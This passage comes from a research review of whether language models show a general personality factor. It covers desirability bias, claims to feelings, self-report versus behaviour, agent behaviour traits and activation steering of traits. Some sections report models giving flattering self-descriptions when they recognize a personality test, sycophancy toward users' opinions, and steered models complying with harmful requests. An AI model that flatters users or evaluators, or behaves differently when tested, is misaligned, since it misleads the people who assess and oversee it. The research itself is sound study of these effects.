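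Desirability can also remove differences instead of creating correlations. In all 401 of its runs in a study by Peereboom and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every item about sadistic cruelty. If every model gave the most desirable answer to every item, no variance would remain and factor analysis would be impossible. Desirability produces a general factor only if some models answer more desirably than others.

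### Making models look good on purpose

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested how easily models can produce socially desirable answers. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered as each persona twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The researchers divided the average change in each trait score by the standard deviation of the changes across personas.

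On an ordinary 60-statement questionnaire, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. Shifts like these would appear as a general factor if models differed in how strongly they tried to make a good impression. The result doesn't show how strongly models try without the instruction, though Okada and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models recognize personality tests and shift toward desirable answers unprompted.

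They then presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs and asked which statement in each pair was more accurate, and by how much. The two statements came from different domains but were about equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. With this format, only 4 of the 45 changes were significant.

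The pairs work because a model's answer depends on the difference between the two statements. Suppose a persona's tendency to endorse a statement about tidiness is 2 and its tendency to endorse one about kindness is 1. If trying to look good adds 3 to each, they become 5 and 4, but the difference is still 1.

However, the scores from pairs matched the personas' intended profiles less closely, though most correlations with those profiles were still at least .50. The weaker match may be partly due to having 30 answers instead of 60.

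Matched pairs can also hide a general factor. If a model really were tidier and kinder than others, both statements in a pair would describe it better, and the effect would largely cancel out. Matched pairs are useful for comparing a model's traits with one another, but if the correlations between domains disappear in this format, those correlations might have come from either flattering self-descriptions or a real general trait.

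### Claims to an inner life

Models also differ in whether they claim to have feelings. Few people deny ever feeling sad, but a chatbot might do so because its developer trained it not to claim human experiences.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, ways of thinking and well-being. They asked one item at a time, without specifying who was answering. They summarized each model's answers to each questionnaire as a score on that questionnaire's first factor or component, then calculated the principal components of the 45 scores.

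The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next two explained 12.0% and 6.8%. The first figure is similar to the 42% to 50% in Musek's human samples, but it is further above what uncorrelated scores would give. That baseline is 20% for Musek's five scores and about 8% for the 45 scores from 50 models here. However, the 47.1% is a share of the variance in the summaries, not in the answers. Each summary keeps only the main difference between models on its questionnaire, so HEXACO, for example, contributes one score instead of six.

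Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the Pinocchio dimension. To interpret it, they had three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rate what endorsing each item implies about a person. The ratings covered six properties, and 289 of the rated items could be matched with the models' answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to endorse items about inner life and to reject socially desirable ones. In a regression with all six properties, the standardized coefficient was .23 for inner life and −.41 for desirability, and the other four properties had no clear effect.

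Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items were related to the component. The rest could be noise or something the students didn't rate. None of the six was simply a tendency to choose high numbers, so response bias might explain some of the remaining variance.

The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. If the models' answers about inner life differ because some models won't claim feelings, the answers should differ less under this instruction. The researchers averaged each model's original answers, giving more weight to items on which the instruction reduced disagreement. This weighted average correlated .86 with the Pinocchio dimension, though the correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests because both scores use the same original answers. The items with the largest reductions included ones about mental imagery,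 inner speech and empathy, which fits the explanation that some models won't claim feelings.

A model's provider does not seem to determine its position. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. Plisiecki and colleagues tentatively attribute the component to post-training, in which developers may reward models both for being agreeable and for not presenting themselves as human, though they doubt that providers aim for a particular position, because models from the same provider differ so much.

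The component resembles the human general factor because desirability is part of it. But the items most strongly related to it don't divide neatly into good and bad, since emotional overwhelm and friendship at work are at one end and impulsivity and loneliness are at the other. Refusing to claim feelings would also affect Big Five scores differently than a general factor would. A model that rejects both "I worry about things" and a statement about feeling other people's pain will score low on neuroticism but also on compassion, a facet of agreeableness.

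A follow-up instrument, the *Pinocchio Inventory (PI-48)*, has two 24-item scales. One measures whether a model attributes distress and other "unsafe" inner states to itself, and the other measures how it portrays the kind of inner life it is permitted to have. If the distinction holds up, a single dimension of claiming experience is too simple, because a model might readily say it is curious and still deny that it suffers.

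### Factors from interviews

All of these studies depend on the answers models choose on a scale. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* instead uses 400 interview-like conversations with various models. The researchers rated the models' behavior with adjectives people commonly use to describe personality, then factor-analyzed the ratings and found five factors, which they named antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness.

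They conclude that humans and models have different traits, but judging by the names, the traits partly overlap. Antagonism is close to low agreeableness, and conscientiousness is one of the Big Five. Notably, these two formed separate factors, whereas most of the Big Five merged when Zierahn and colleagues used a questionnaire.

One possible reason is that a conversation gives a model more opportunities to be kind but careless than a scale from 1 to 5 does. Another is that the distinctions came from the adjectives. Raters know that "rude" and "careless" mean different things, and the factors may partly reflect those meanings, as Shweder and D'Andrade argued about ratings of people. Each row was a conversation, not a model, so the factors may also combine differences between models with differences between conversations. There could still be a general factor above the five if they correlate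 strongly enough.

### Which of these resembles the human general factor

The table shows what each explanation predicts for two domains that the human general factor links in opposite directions.

| Models differ in | Mostly forward-keyed questionnaire | Half the items reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to choose high numbers | Agreeableness and neuroticism rise together | No effect on the scores |
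| Willingness to claim feelings | Both rise if the items mention feelings | Smaller effect if reverse-keyed items also mention feelings |
| Favorable self-description | Agreeableness rises and neuroticism falls | Same effect |
| A real general trait | Agreeableness rises and neuroticism falls | Same effect |

Response bias is not a counterpart of the human general factor, because it does not depend on whether a trait is good and it disappears from the scores when a questionnaire is balanced. Models do differ in how readily they claim feelings in their answers, but this difference has no obvious equivalent among people, who nearly all take their own feelings for granted.

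Favorable self-description most closely matches the pattern in models' answers. It links the same traits in the same direction, and critics of the human general factor think it explains much of that factor too. Researchers have long disputed whether the human factor reflects social effectiveness, and the same question arises about whether models have a real general trait. A self-report questionnaire cannot settle it, but neutral wording could help, as it did in Bäckström and colleagues' experiment with people.

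The dispute is harder to settle for models than for people because developers reward assistants during post-training for being kind, reliable and even-tempered. Models with more of this training may both describe themselves more favorably and behave better. For people, the best evidence came from comparing self-ratings with other people's ratings. The equivalent for models is to check whether models that describe themselves as kind also do more reliable work.

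## Whether questionnaire factors appear in behaviour

Even in people, self-reported traits predict behavior only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a broad trait rarely correlates above about .20 with a specific behavior. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* gives a figure of around .30. People's intentions predict their behavior better. In a meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, intentions to do a particular thing correlated about .47 with doing it.

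The correlations for traits are low partly because a single act depends on much besides the trait. Suppose a kindness questionnaire correlates .20 with how kindly people act on one occasion, and kindness on any two occasions correlates .10. The questionnaire will then correlate .53 with people's average kindness over 20 occasions, because the other influences on each act mostly cancel out. The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued for this kind of averaging in 1979. Studies of language models also need to average over many occasions, because otherwise a correlation near zero may only mean that the researchers observed too little behaviour.

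### A questionnaire written for models

If a model's extraversion score does not predict its behaviour, extraversion may be the wrong trait for a chatbot. Contreras tried to rule this out by writing items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with users too readily. Of his 300 items, 240 are statements that a model rates from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

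He factor-analyzed the 240 statements with an oblique rotation and settled on five factors, which use 100 of the statements. A standard statistical rule gave 19 factors, but most of these were small and hard to interpret. The five factors from the first half of the runs matched those from the second half with congruences of at least .957. Both halves came from the same 25 language models, so the match shows that these models answer consistently, but it doesn't show that a new set of models would produce the same factors. The comparative fit index was poor, at .646 for the better of his two confirmatory factor models.

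The factors do not match the Big Five. None of their 25 correlations with Big Five scores was significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest was .53, between boldness and extraversion, and 25 models are too few to rule out some overlap.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five responses to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on statements such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three language models also rated the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models. The table shows how the ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores and with each other.

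| Factor | How high scorers describe themselves | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, engage | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | Stay in scope, withhold judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | Original, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
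| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Self-reports and human ratings had an average correlation of .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). Noise in the ratings can't explain most of this disagreement. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of .62, so a perfect questionnaire could have correlated about .78 with them (roughly the square root of .62), but the correlation was −.14. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

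Verbosity is a partial exception. Its human ratings had a reliability of only .31, which limits their correlation with self-reports to about .56. The observed correlation was .40, or 71% of that limit, but the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12), though it predicted how often the model offered further help somewhat better (r = .35).

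A larger set of requests might give a different result. On the four requests meant to bring out guardedness, self-report correlated .35 with human ratings, which suggests that the other 16 gave models little reason to be guarded. But on the four meant to bring out responsiveness, the correlation was −.42. Each model had only six to nine ratings on each set of four, so neither correlation is dependable.

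### Why reliable scores predicted so little

All five scales had an alpha of at least .930. This reliability shows that something consistent affects a model's answers, but doesn't identify the cause. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches models to describe themselves consistently as helpful assistants without making their behavior match that description.

Response bias may also contribute. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, but the factor analysis grouped them so that every item counts in the same direction on each of the four scales other than verbosity. A model scores high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including one about following instructions exactly and another about using its own judgment. It scores high on boldness by agreeing both that it states things plainly without qualification and that it adds reminders that individual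 situations differ. Contreras accepts that a readiness to agree may have inflated his reliability figures, but it cannot be the only influence, because that alone would produce one factor instead of five.

Models' scores on the statements also did not predict their answers to the 60 situation items, with an average correlation of −.07 between scores matched by topic. If models had an accurate general picture of their own conduct, the two sets of scores should have agreed at least somewhat.

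For Responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference was only just significant (p = .04), and this was one of several possible comparisons. But the correlation with model ratings did not weaken when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. Models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they judge one another. A researcher who checked self-reports only against model ratings could then mistake this shared idea for accurate self-knowledge.

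### Correlations among the five factors

The strongest correlations among Contreras's factors were .38 between deference and verbosity and −.35 between responsiveness and boldness. With boldness reversed, all ten correlations are positive and average .17, compared with .23 for the Big Five in Musek's human data. These correlations could reflect a weak higher factor, with responsive, deferential, guarded and wordy models at one end and bold ones at the other. Unlike the human general factor, it would not clearly separate good traits from bad.

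The models' scale scores correlated differently from the factors. Deference and guardedness correlated .09 as factors but −.64 as scores. The other large correlations between scores were −.63 for responsiveness and boldness and .43 for responsiveness and deference. A tendency to agree would produce all three signs, because agreeing raises guardedness and boldness scores but lowers responsiveness and deference scores. Contreras did not fit a second-order model, which would probably have been inconclusive with five factors, 25 language models and two conflicting sets of correlations.

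### Big Five scores and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to human questionnaires with their behavior in tasks. Twelve post-trained models took a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, then completed tasks measuring risk-taking, stereotyping, sycophancy and two forms of honesty. The risk task was a card game in which turning over more cards could bring larger rewards or a penalty. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

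The expected direction of the relation between each trait and task came from human research. About 24% of the relations were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model had the highest share of relations in the expected direction, at 82%. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither result was clearly above chance.

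These results don't show whether more agreeable models behave differently from less agreeable ones. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, using runs with different system prompts and degrees of randomness. If a model's traits hardly change between runs, such a test has little variation to detect.

The study also compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which is more relevant to a general factor. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness clearly predicted self-regulation. After post-training, all five domains did, with neuroticism predicting less self-regulation and the other four predicting more. Post-training made the self-reports more like human self-reports that show a general factor of personality, but there was little sign of a matching change in behavior on the tasks.

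Results were similar for personas. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. However, sycophancy is only one form of agreeableness, and a person can be kind without changing her mind about a moral dilemma.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, measured how likely eight open models were to give particular replies to real users' questions, rather than using special tasks. The replies came from an earlier study in which 681 people rated how closely each one matched their own thinking. A reply counted toward a trait if its ratings correlated at least .3, positively or negatively, with people's scores on that trait. For each trait, the researchers then averaged the log-probabilities that a model gave to the replies that counted toward it.

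Two questionnaires gave similar rankings of the Big Five from strongest to weakest within each model, with an average rank correlation of .77. The rankings from the models' replies correlated only .26 and .11 with those from the two questionnaires. On the longer questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers, compared with 9% expected by chance. For the replies, it explained about 2%, no better than chance.

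The wording of questionnaires may explain the difference. An item about having a forgiving nature plainly concerns agreeableness, while the trait is less obvious in a user question about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Models were good at identifying the trait behind questionnaire items but performed near chance at identifying it from the user questions and replies. They could therefore answer similar items similarly because they recognize the topic, even if they have no corresponding trait.

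The reply scores may miss real traits, though, because the probability of a reply depends on how ordinary its wording is as well as on the attitude it expresses. The scoring formula also doesn't reverse replies that correlate negatively with a trait. If there are many such replies, those typical of agreeable and disagreeable people would partly cancel out. The study is good evidence that consistent questionnaire answers can arise without consistent traits, but weaker evidence that the traits are absent.

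### When self-reports do predict behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues, who include the main researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the Big Five were too broad and that asking about traits and testing behavior in separate conversations was too demanding a test. They based new questions on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. Each question concerned one specific act, such as turning over cards carefully in an upcoming game.

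The study tested 11 models on four tasks, with about 54 runs per model and task. Within each model, it correlated questionnaire answers with behaviour across runs. The table shows the average correlations and how well behaviour matched between the two types of session.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior itself |
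|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the first three tasks averaged .40, similar to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on these tasks, so the kind of question clearly mattered. This fits the finding in humans that a narrow measure often predicts a narrow outcome better than a broad one does.

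The result for sycophancy is less encouraging. The questionnaire influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict, because its questions described one of two opposite policies and models tended to adopt the one they had just considered. Without the questions in the conversation, the models behaved differently, and their earlier answers did not predict their behaviour. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across all the tasks, and adding personas did not help any of the other nine models.

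Honesty is the best case for a lasting link between questionnaire answers and behaviour, since most of the correlation remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. The correlation for implicit bias was even more stable, but in the wrong direction. In runs where the model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias, its answers were more stereotyped. The researchers consider this consistent with their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Anyone who took the stated intention at face value would still wrongly expect less stereotyped answers.

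These results still don't support the Big Five as a description of models' behavior. The questions that predicted behavior measured attitudes and intentions about single acts, and their success on one task is little evidence about whether honest models are also less sycophantic.

### Six factors from agents' behavior

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* looks for factors in what models do rather than in their self-reports. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The researchers gathered 345,667 public records of agents at work and analyzed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, including programming, research and customer dialogue.

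They calculated 318 features from each record. Of these, 211 describe the order and frequency of actions such as planning and checking, and 107 describe the agent's choice of words. They adjusted every feature for the task and for the software that connected the model to its tools, then applied three tests. A model had to show the feature consistently within a task, differences between models had to carry over to other tasks, and the feature had to vary enough between models. Of the 179 features that passed the first test, 61 (about a third) did not carry over well to other tasks. The 79 features that passed all three tests yielded six factors.

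| Factor | What high scorers do | Average congruence when one task is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | State their next step almost every time | .99 |
| Deliberate | Analyze what they have seen before acting | .99 |
| Talkative | Write full sentences instead of terse notes | .97 |
| Responsible | Use words such as "we", "you" and "please" | .97 |
| Energetic | Narrate their checking, with cheerful remarks | .93 |
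| Absolutist | Use words such as "not", "never" and "always" | .91 |

The first two factors concern working style and come from the action features, while the other four concern writing style and come from the word features. To test their stability, the researchers repeated the procedure 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time. Both working-style factors reappeared every time, but the number of writing-style factors varied from three to six. The absolutist factor had a congruence of only .61 without the programming tasks and no match without the dialogue tasks.

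This is better evidence of stable differences than any of the questionnaires provide, but some of the structure comes from how the features are defined. If a model plans at 60% of its steps, planning will follow about 60% of its steps of any other kind, unless the order matters. Many of the planful features measure such sequences, so they rise together when a model plans more often. The action labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them. On a sample of 56 steps, its agreement with a human was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A consistent labeling error could produce a stable factor with a misleading name.

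Some of the factor names also suggest more about a model's character than the features support. A "responsible" model writes as if it were working alongside the reader, but it need not be dependable. An "energetic" model writes that it is checking something, in a pleased tone. Planfulness comes closest to an ordinary trait, and it was the only factor that correlated positively with task success (r = .38). None of the six factors measures whether an agent is honest, kind or willing to break rules to finish a job.

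The factors had almost no relation to self-reported Big Five scores, with an average absolute correlation of .11. The researchers matched four of them to Big Five domains in advance, and the best correlation in the expected direction was .12, between planfulness and conscientiousness. The correlation between the energetic factor and extraversion was .07. The matching may partly explain these weak correlations, since polite pronouns are a narrow sign of agreeableness, but Contreras found a similar result using human ratings.

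### Whether there is a higher level in behavior

None of these studies tested for more than one level of traits. Han, Song, Kocielnik and their colleagues started from traits that others had defined, and Contreras stopped at his five factors. The researchers who studied agents could not have found a higher level because they analyzed actions and words separately, and within each set they used a rotation that makes the factors uncorrelated.

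Factors from the two sets can still correlate with each other. Calculated from the published scores for 78 models, the correlation between planful and responsible is about −.49, stronger than the −.29 that their relations with release date alone would produce. But 15 of the 18 OpenAI models are less planful and more responsible than average, so much of the correlation may come from one company's style. The negative correlation is also evidence against a general factor of good conduct, which should make planning and cooperation rise together, but only if these two factors measure planning and cooperation.

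## Trait directions inside the network

Questionnaires and behavioral tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers can also study the activations, the numbers that the network computes while the model writes. They can find a pattern in the activations that correlates with kindness, strengthen it, and check whether the model also becomes more reliable. These experiments can test the predictions about traits as common causes, summaries or networks more directly than most research on people.

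### How to extract a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual method in *Persona Vectors*, where they applied it to undesirable traits such as sycophancy. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used it for both ends of each Big Five domain, such as "compassionate" and "self-interested" for agreeableness. For each end, the method has four steps:

1. A language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions (show the trait, or avoid it) and 40 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The researchers keep half of the questions for testing.
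2. The model under study answers the other questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers record the activations at one layer while the model writes, and average them over each set of answers.
4. They subtract the average for the trait-avoiding answers from the average for the trait-showing ones.

The difference between the two averages is the trait direction, which Chen and colleagues call a persona vector. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, averaging (3, 1, 2) in compassionate answers and (1, 1, 3) in the others. The direction would be (2, 0, −1). The topic of the questions cancels out because both sets answer the same questions. Any other difference between the sets remains, so if the compassionate answers are also more careful, the direction will include some carefulness.

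To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while it writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. In the example, setting α = 0.5 adds (1, 0, −0.5) to h. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

The method often works well. Feng and colleagues steered a model with the "outgoing" direction and had another language model rate how outgoing its answers were. The average rating rose from 45 out of 100 to 98 at α = 2, and fell to 23 at α = −1. Experts' ratings of 200 answers agreed closely with the rating model's. The "self-interested" direction had much less effect, raising its rating only from 8 to 21, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. The results also depend on which layer is steered. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, layer 20 gave an average rating of 71 across the ten directions,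 while the other four layers they tried gave 51 to 57.

Steering shows that adding a direction changes what the model writes, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering.

### Comparing 385 traits with human impressions

Trait structure is hard to study with only a handful of directions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng and colleagues extracted 385 directions from Qwen 2.5-7B and compared them with human ratings of fictional characters. The 77 million ratings came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers placed characters on scales such as cowardly–brave. For each pair of scales, the researchers calculated the correlation across 2,000 characters. If people rate brave characters as loyal too, the two scales correlate positively.

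Geng and colleagues had Qwen respond to ten everyday situations per scale while playing characters from the quiz. A typical prompt cast it as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They used characters because Qwen often would not act out a bad trait when the prompt gave only the trait word. Those prompts produced too few usable answers at the harmful end of 18 of the 54 morally loaded scales, whereas prompts with both a character and the trait word produced enough for all 54. For each end of a scale, they kept the answers that clearly showed the trait and averaged each of the 3,584 activations at layer 20 across those answers. Subtracting one end's averages from the other's gave the scale's direction. They then correlated every pair of directions.

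The model's correlations between scales closely matched the human ones (r = .77 across 73,920 pairs of scales). Near-synonyms don't seem to explain most of this match. Any model that encodes word meanings would give "friendly" and "warm" similar directions, but the correlation was still .71 after Geng and colleagues removed pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms. The match was best for scales such as empath–psychopath and worst for scales that hardly apply to most characters, such as Greek–Roman.

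The human table describes impressions of characters, not the traits of real people. Two random halves of the raters produced almost identical tables (r = .998). This shows that people agree about characters, but it doesn't show that kind people are reliable in real life. The table also reflects the implicit personality theories of writers and raters, and a model that had learned those theories would match it well.

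Some of the match is also circular, because Geng and colleagues used human ratings to choose the characters, taking the five with the most extreme ratings for each end of a scale. If raters also saw the five kindest characters as reliable, Qwen's answers in those roles may combine kindness with reliability for that reason. To check this, they compared prompts on 220 scales where every method worked. The match was .78 when the prompts used both characters and trait words and .64 when they used trait words alone, so the characters contributed something, but most of the match did not depend on them.

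The directions also carried over to other text. Geng and colleagues gave Qwen quotations from 256 characters it had not played and compared its activations with each direction. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of .33 with the human ratings. Most of the failures involved characters whose speech differs from their nature, such as Little John, whose blunt lines made him seem cold although people rate him as warm. The study tested how the model reads other people's words, but not whether it uses the same geometry to produce its own behavior.

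### Warmth and competence

Two components accounted for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions. The larger, at 37%, concerned intellectual competence and included scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, precise–vague and diligent–lazy. The second, at 22%, concerned social warmth and included warm–cold, forgiving–vengeful and joyful–miserable. The third component accounted for less than 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same two dimensions in 1968 in people's judgments of which trait words go together.

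Neither component matches a metatrait well. Diligence groups with competence, while forgiveness and cheerfulness group with warmth, so conscientiousness seems largely separate from agreeableness and low neuroticism, the other two parts of stability.

It is less clear whether the result supports a general factor, because both components run from good to bad. A researcher who expected a general factor could choose the axis halfway between them, which would run from cold and ignorant to warm and knowledgeable. That axis would explain about 30% of the variance (the average of 37% and 22%), which is less than competence explains. The percentages also depend on which scales the quiz includes. If more of them had been about friendliness, warmth might have come first.

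It takes 21 components to explain 90% of the variance, so two broad dimensions don't capture the whole structure. When Geng and colleagues removed the competence component from every direction, the match with the human table was still .61.

### Steering one trait and measuring the others

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) used steering to test the metatraits in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They made each direction from 1,000 short statements, half expressing a trait ("I like to see the best in others") and half its opposite. The model processed each statement as its own reply to "Tell me about yourself", and they took half the difference between the average activations for the two sets. They then steered 13 models toward and away from each Big Five trait at ten strengths, from zero to the most effective, and scored the models' answers to everyday dilemmas on all five traits.

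For every pair of traits, they correlated the two traits' scores across the ten steering strengths. Each pair had up to four usable correlations, because they steered both traits in both directions. They counted a pair as matching the human pattern only if every usable correlation had the predicted sign.

| Pair | Predicted correlation | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
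| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

In total, 24 of the 52 cases matched (46%), and no model matched on all four pairs. Blas and colleagues conclude that the pattern departs from the two metatraits, but four random signs would all be correct only 6% of the time, so a 46% match rate is stronger evidence than it may seem. The true chance level is higher than 6%, because the signs are probably related and some pairs had fewer than four usable correlations, but it can hardly exceed 50%. Agreeableness therefore seems to be linked to both conscientiousness and neuroticism, its partners in stability, but those two do not seem to be linked to each other in the predicted way. The evidence for plasticity is weak.

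The test also uses only the signs of the correlations, so a tiny side effect counts as much as a large one. A general factor would produce the same four signs, so even a perfect result would not have shown that there are two metatraits. The scoring may also have added overlap between traits. When Blas and colleagues varied the steering strength, they scored answers with classifiers trained on the statements that had produced the directions. If the statements about kindness also mention keeping promises, the conscientiousness classifier will respond to kind answers.

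A side effect would also be hard to interpret. If stability is a common cause of agreeableness and conscientiousness, changing agreeableness alone should leave conscientiousness unchanged. A change in conscientiousness would support the common cause only if steering along the agreeableness direction also changes stability. Otherwise, it suggests that the traits influence each other or overlap in meaning. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by steering along a direction for stability and checking whether its three domains change in proportion to their loadings.

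Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used tests of social skills to look for side effects of steering. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter model, they found one feature for each Big Five trait and steered with it. They chose this method partly because ordinary mean-difference directions can disrupt a model's answers. When they steered toward neuroticism with a mean-difference direction, only 14% of the answers were usable.

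Steering toward conscientiousness improved responsibility, ethical competence and teamwork. Steering toward agreeableness also improved ethical competence. Steering toward neuroticism made the model worse at regulating its goals and following rules, but better on a test of its capacity for social warmth. These results connect neuroticism with low conscientiousness but not with low agreeableness. Blas and colleagues found the reverse. The difference could come from the models, the directions or the tests, so neither pattern is reliable yet. Neither study found the uniform rise in good traits that a strong general factor would produce.

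### How much the directions overlap

Researchers can also compare the directions themselves by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. If two traits share a mechanism, their directions might have a large cosine, but studies disagree about how much the Big Five directions overlap.

Feng and colleagues call their trait directions "approximately orthogonal", meaning nearly perpendicular. Several of the cosines between them are too high to fit that description, including .75 for calm and dependable, .64 for outgoing and careless, and .60 for nervous and careless. The researchers suggest that these values reflect stereotypes in the training text.

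The side effects of steering were smaller than such cosines suggest. At α = 2, the "nervous" direction raised the nervousness rating by 84 points and the carelessness rating by only 15. At α = 1, the "careless" direction raised carelessness by 81 points. If the two directions are about equally long and side effects are proportional to the cosine, the "nervous" direction at α = 1 should have raised carelessness by about 49 points (.60 × 81). The actual increase was 8 points. Perhaps the rest of the "nervous" direction counteracts carelessness, or perhaps the model becomes careless only when steered strongly enough.

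In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the "outgoing" direction at a fixed strength and varied the "compassionate" one. Agreeableness ratings changed by about 5 points per step and extraversion ratings by 0.6. Their claim that this proves the traits are causally independent is too strong, because both ratings started at about 80 to 90 out of 100 and had little room to rise, and the experiment tested only one pair of traits.

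Their safety test gives better evidence on whether a general factor exists. Without steering, the model complied with 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. Steering with the "careless" direction raised this to 29.1% and "inventive" raised it to 29.8%, while "nervous" lowered it to 21.1% and "consistent" to 20.5%. If a single factor ran from bad to good character, the nervous model should have been less safe and the inventive one safer. However, the differences are small, and a nervous model may refuse more requests because it is more cautious.

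Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, conclude instead that personality traits occupy a shared space with few dimensions. They used thousands of texts labeled high or low on each Big Five trait, calculated the difference in average activations between high and low texts at each layer, and combined the layers into one direction per trait. In four models, three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance among the five directions.

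Five perpendicular directions of equal length would put 60% of the variance into three components, or 75% if the analysis first subtracts their average. The observed figures are well above both, so the directions probably overlap. But they may have differed in length. If a trait's direction changes from layer to layer, combining the layers shortens it, and a short direction adds little variance. Three long directions and two short ones could give a high figure even if all five were perpendicular.

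Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that the directions for different Big Five traits were nearly perpendicular. They had Llama 3.3 70B complete a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then recorded its activations while it answered other questions in character. They used regression, rather than subtracting averages, to find the direction that best predicted each trait score. The directions also distinguished adjectives for high and low levels of each trait.

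They also looked for the directions along which activations varied most, and these tended to align across traits. This alignment alone is poor evidence for a general factor, because the characters were the same for every trait and may have differed most in something unrelated to personality. These directions did not steer the model reliably either.

### How extraction can create or hide overlap

The choice between subtracting averages and using regression could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose kindness and reliability each add their own pattern to the activations, with equal strength and almost no noise. The table shows the cosine between the two extracted directions.

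| Cosine between the patterns in the network | Correlation between the traits in the examples | Directions from averages | Directions from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | .50 | .80 | 0 |
| .50 | 0 | .50 | −.50 |
| .50 | .50 | .93 | −.50 |

In the second row, the network represents the traits completely separately, but the kind examples are also more reliable than the unkind ones. The kindness direction is therefore the kindness pattern plus half of the reliability pattern, and the reliability direction is the reliability pattern plus half of the kindness pattern. Their cosine is (.5 + .5) / (1 + .25) = .80, so a moderate correlation in the examples produces a very large overlap between the directions.

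Regression avoids this because it isolates what predicts kindness. If the kindness and reliability patterns overlap, the kindness direction must point partly away from the reliability pattern, which makes the cosine negative. A researcher who expected shared mechanisms to give positive cosines would draw the wrong conclusion.

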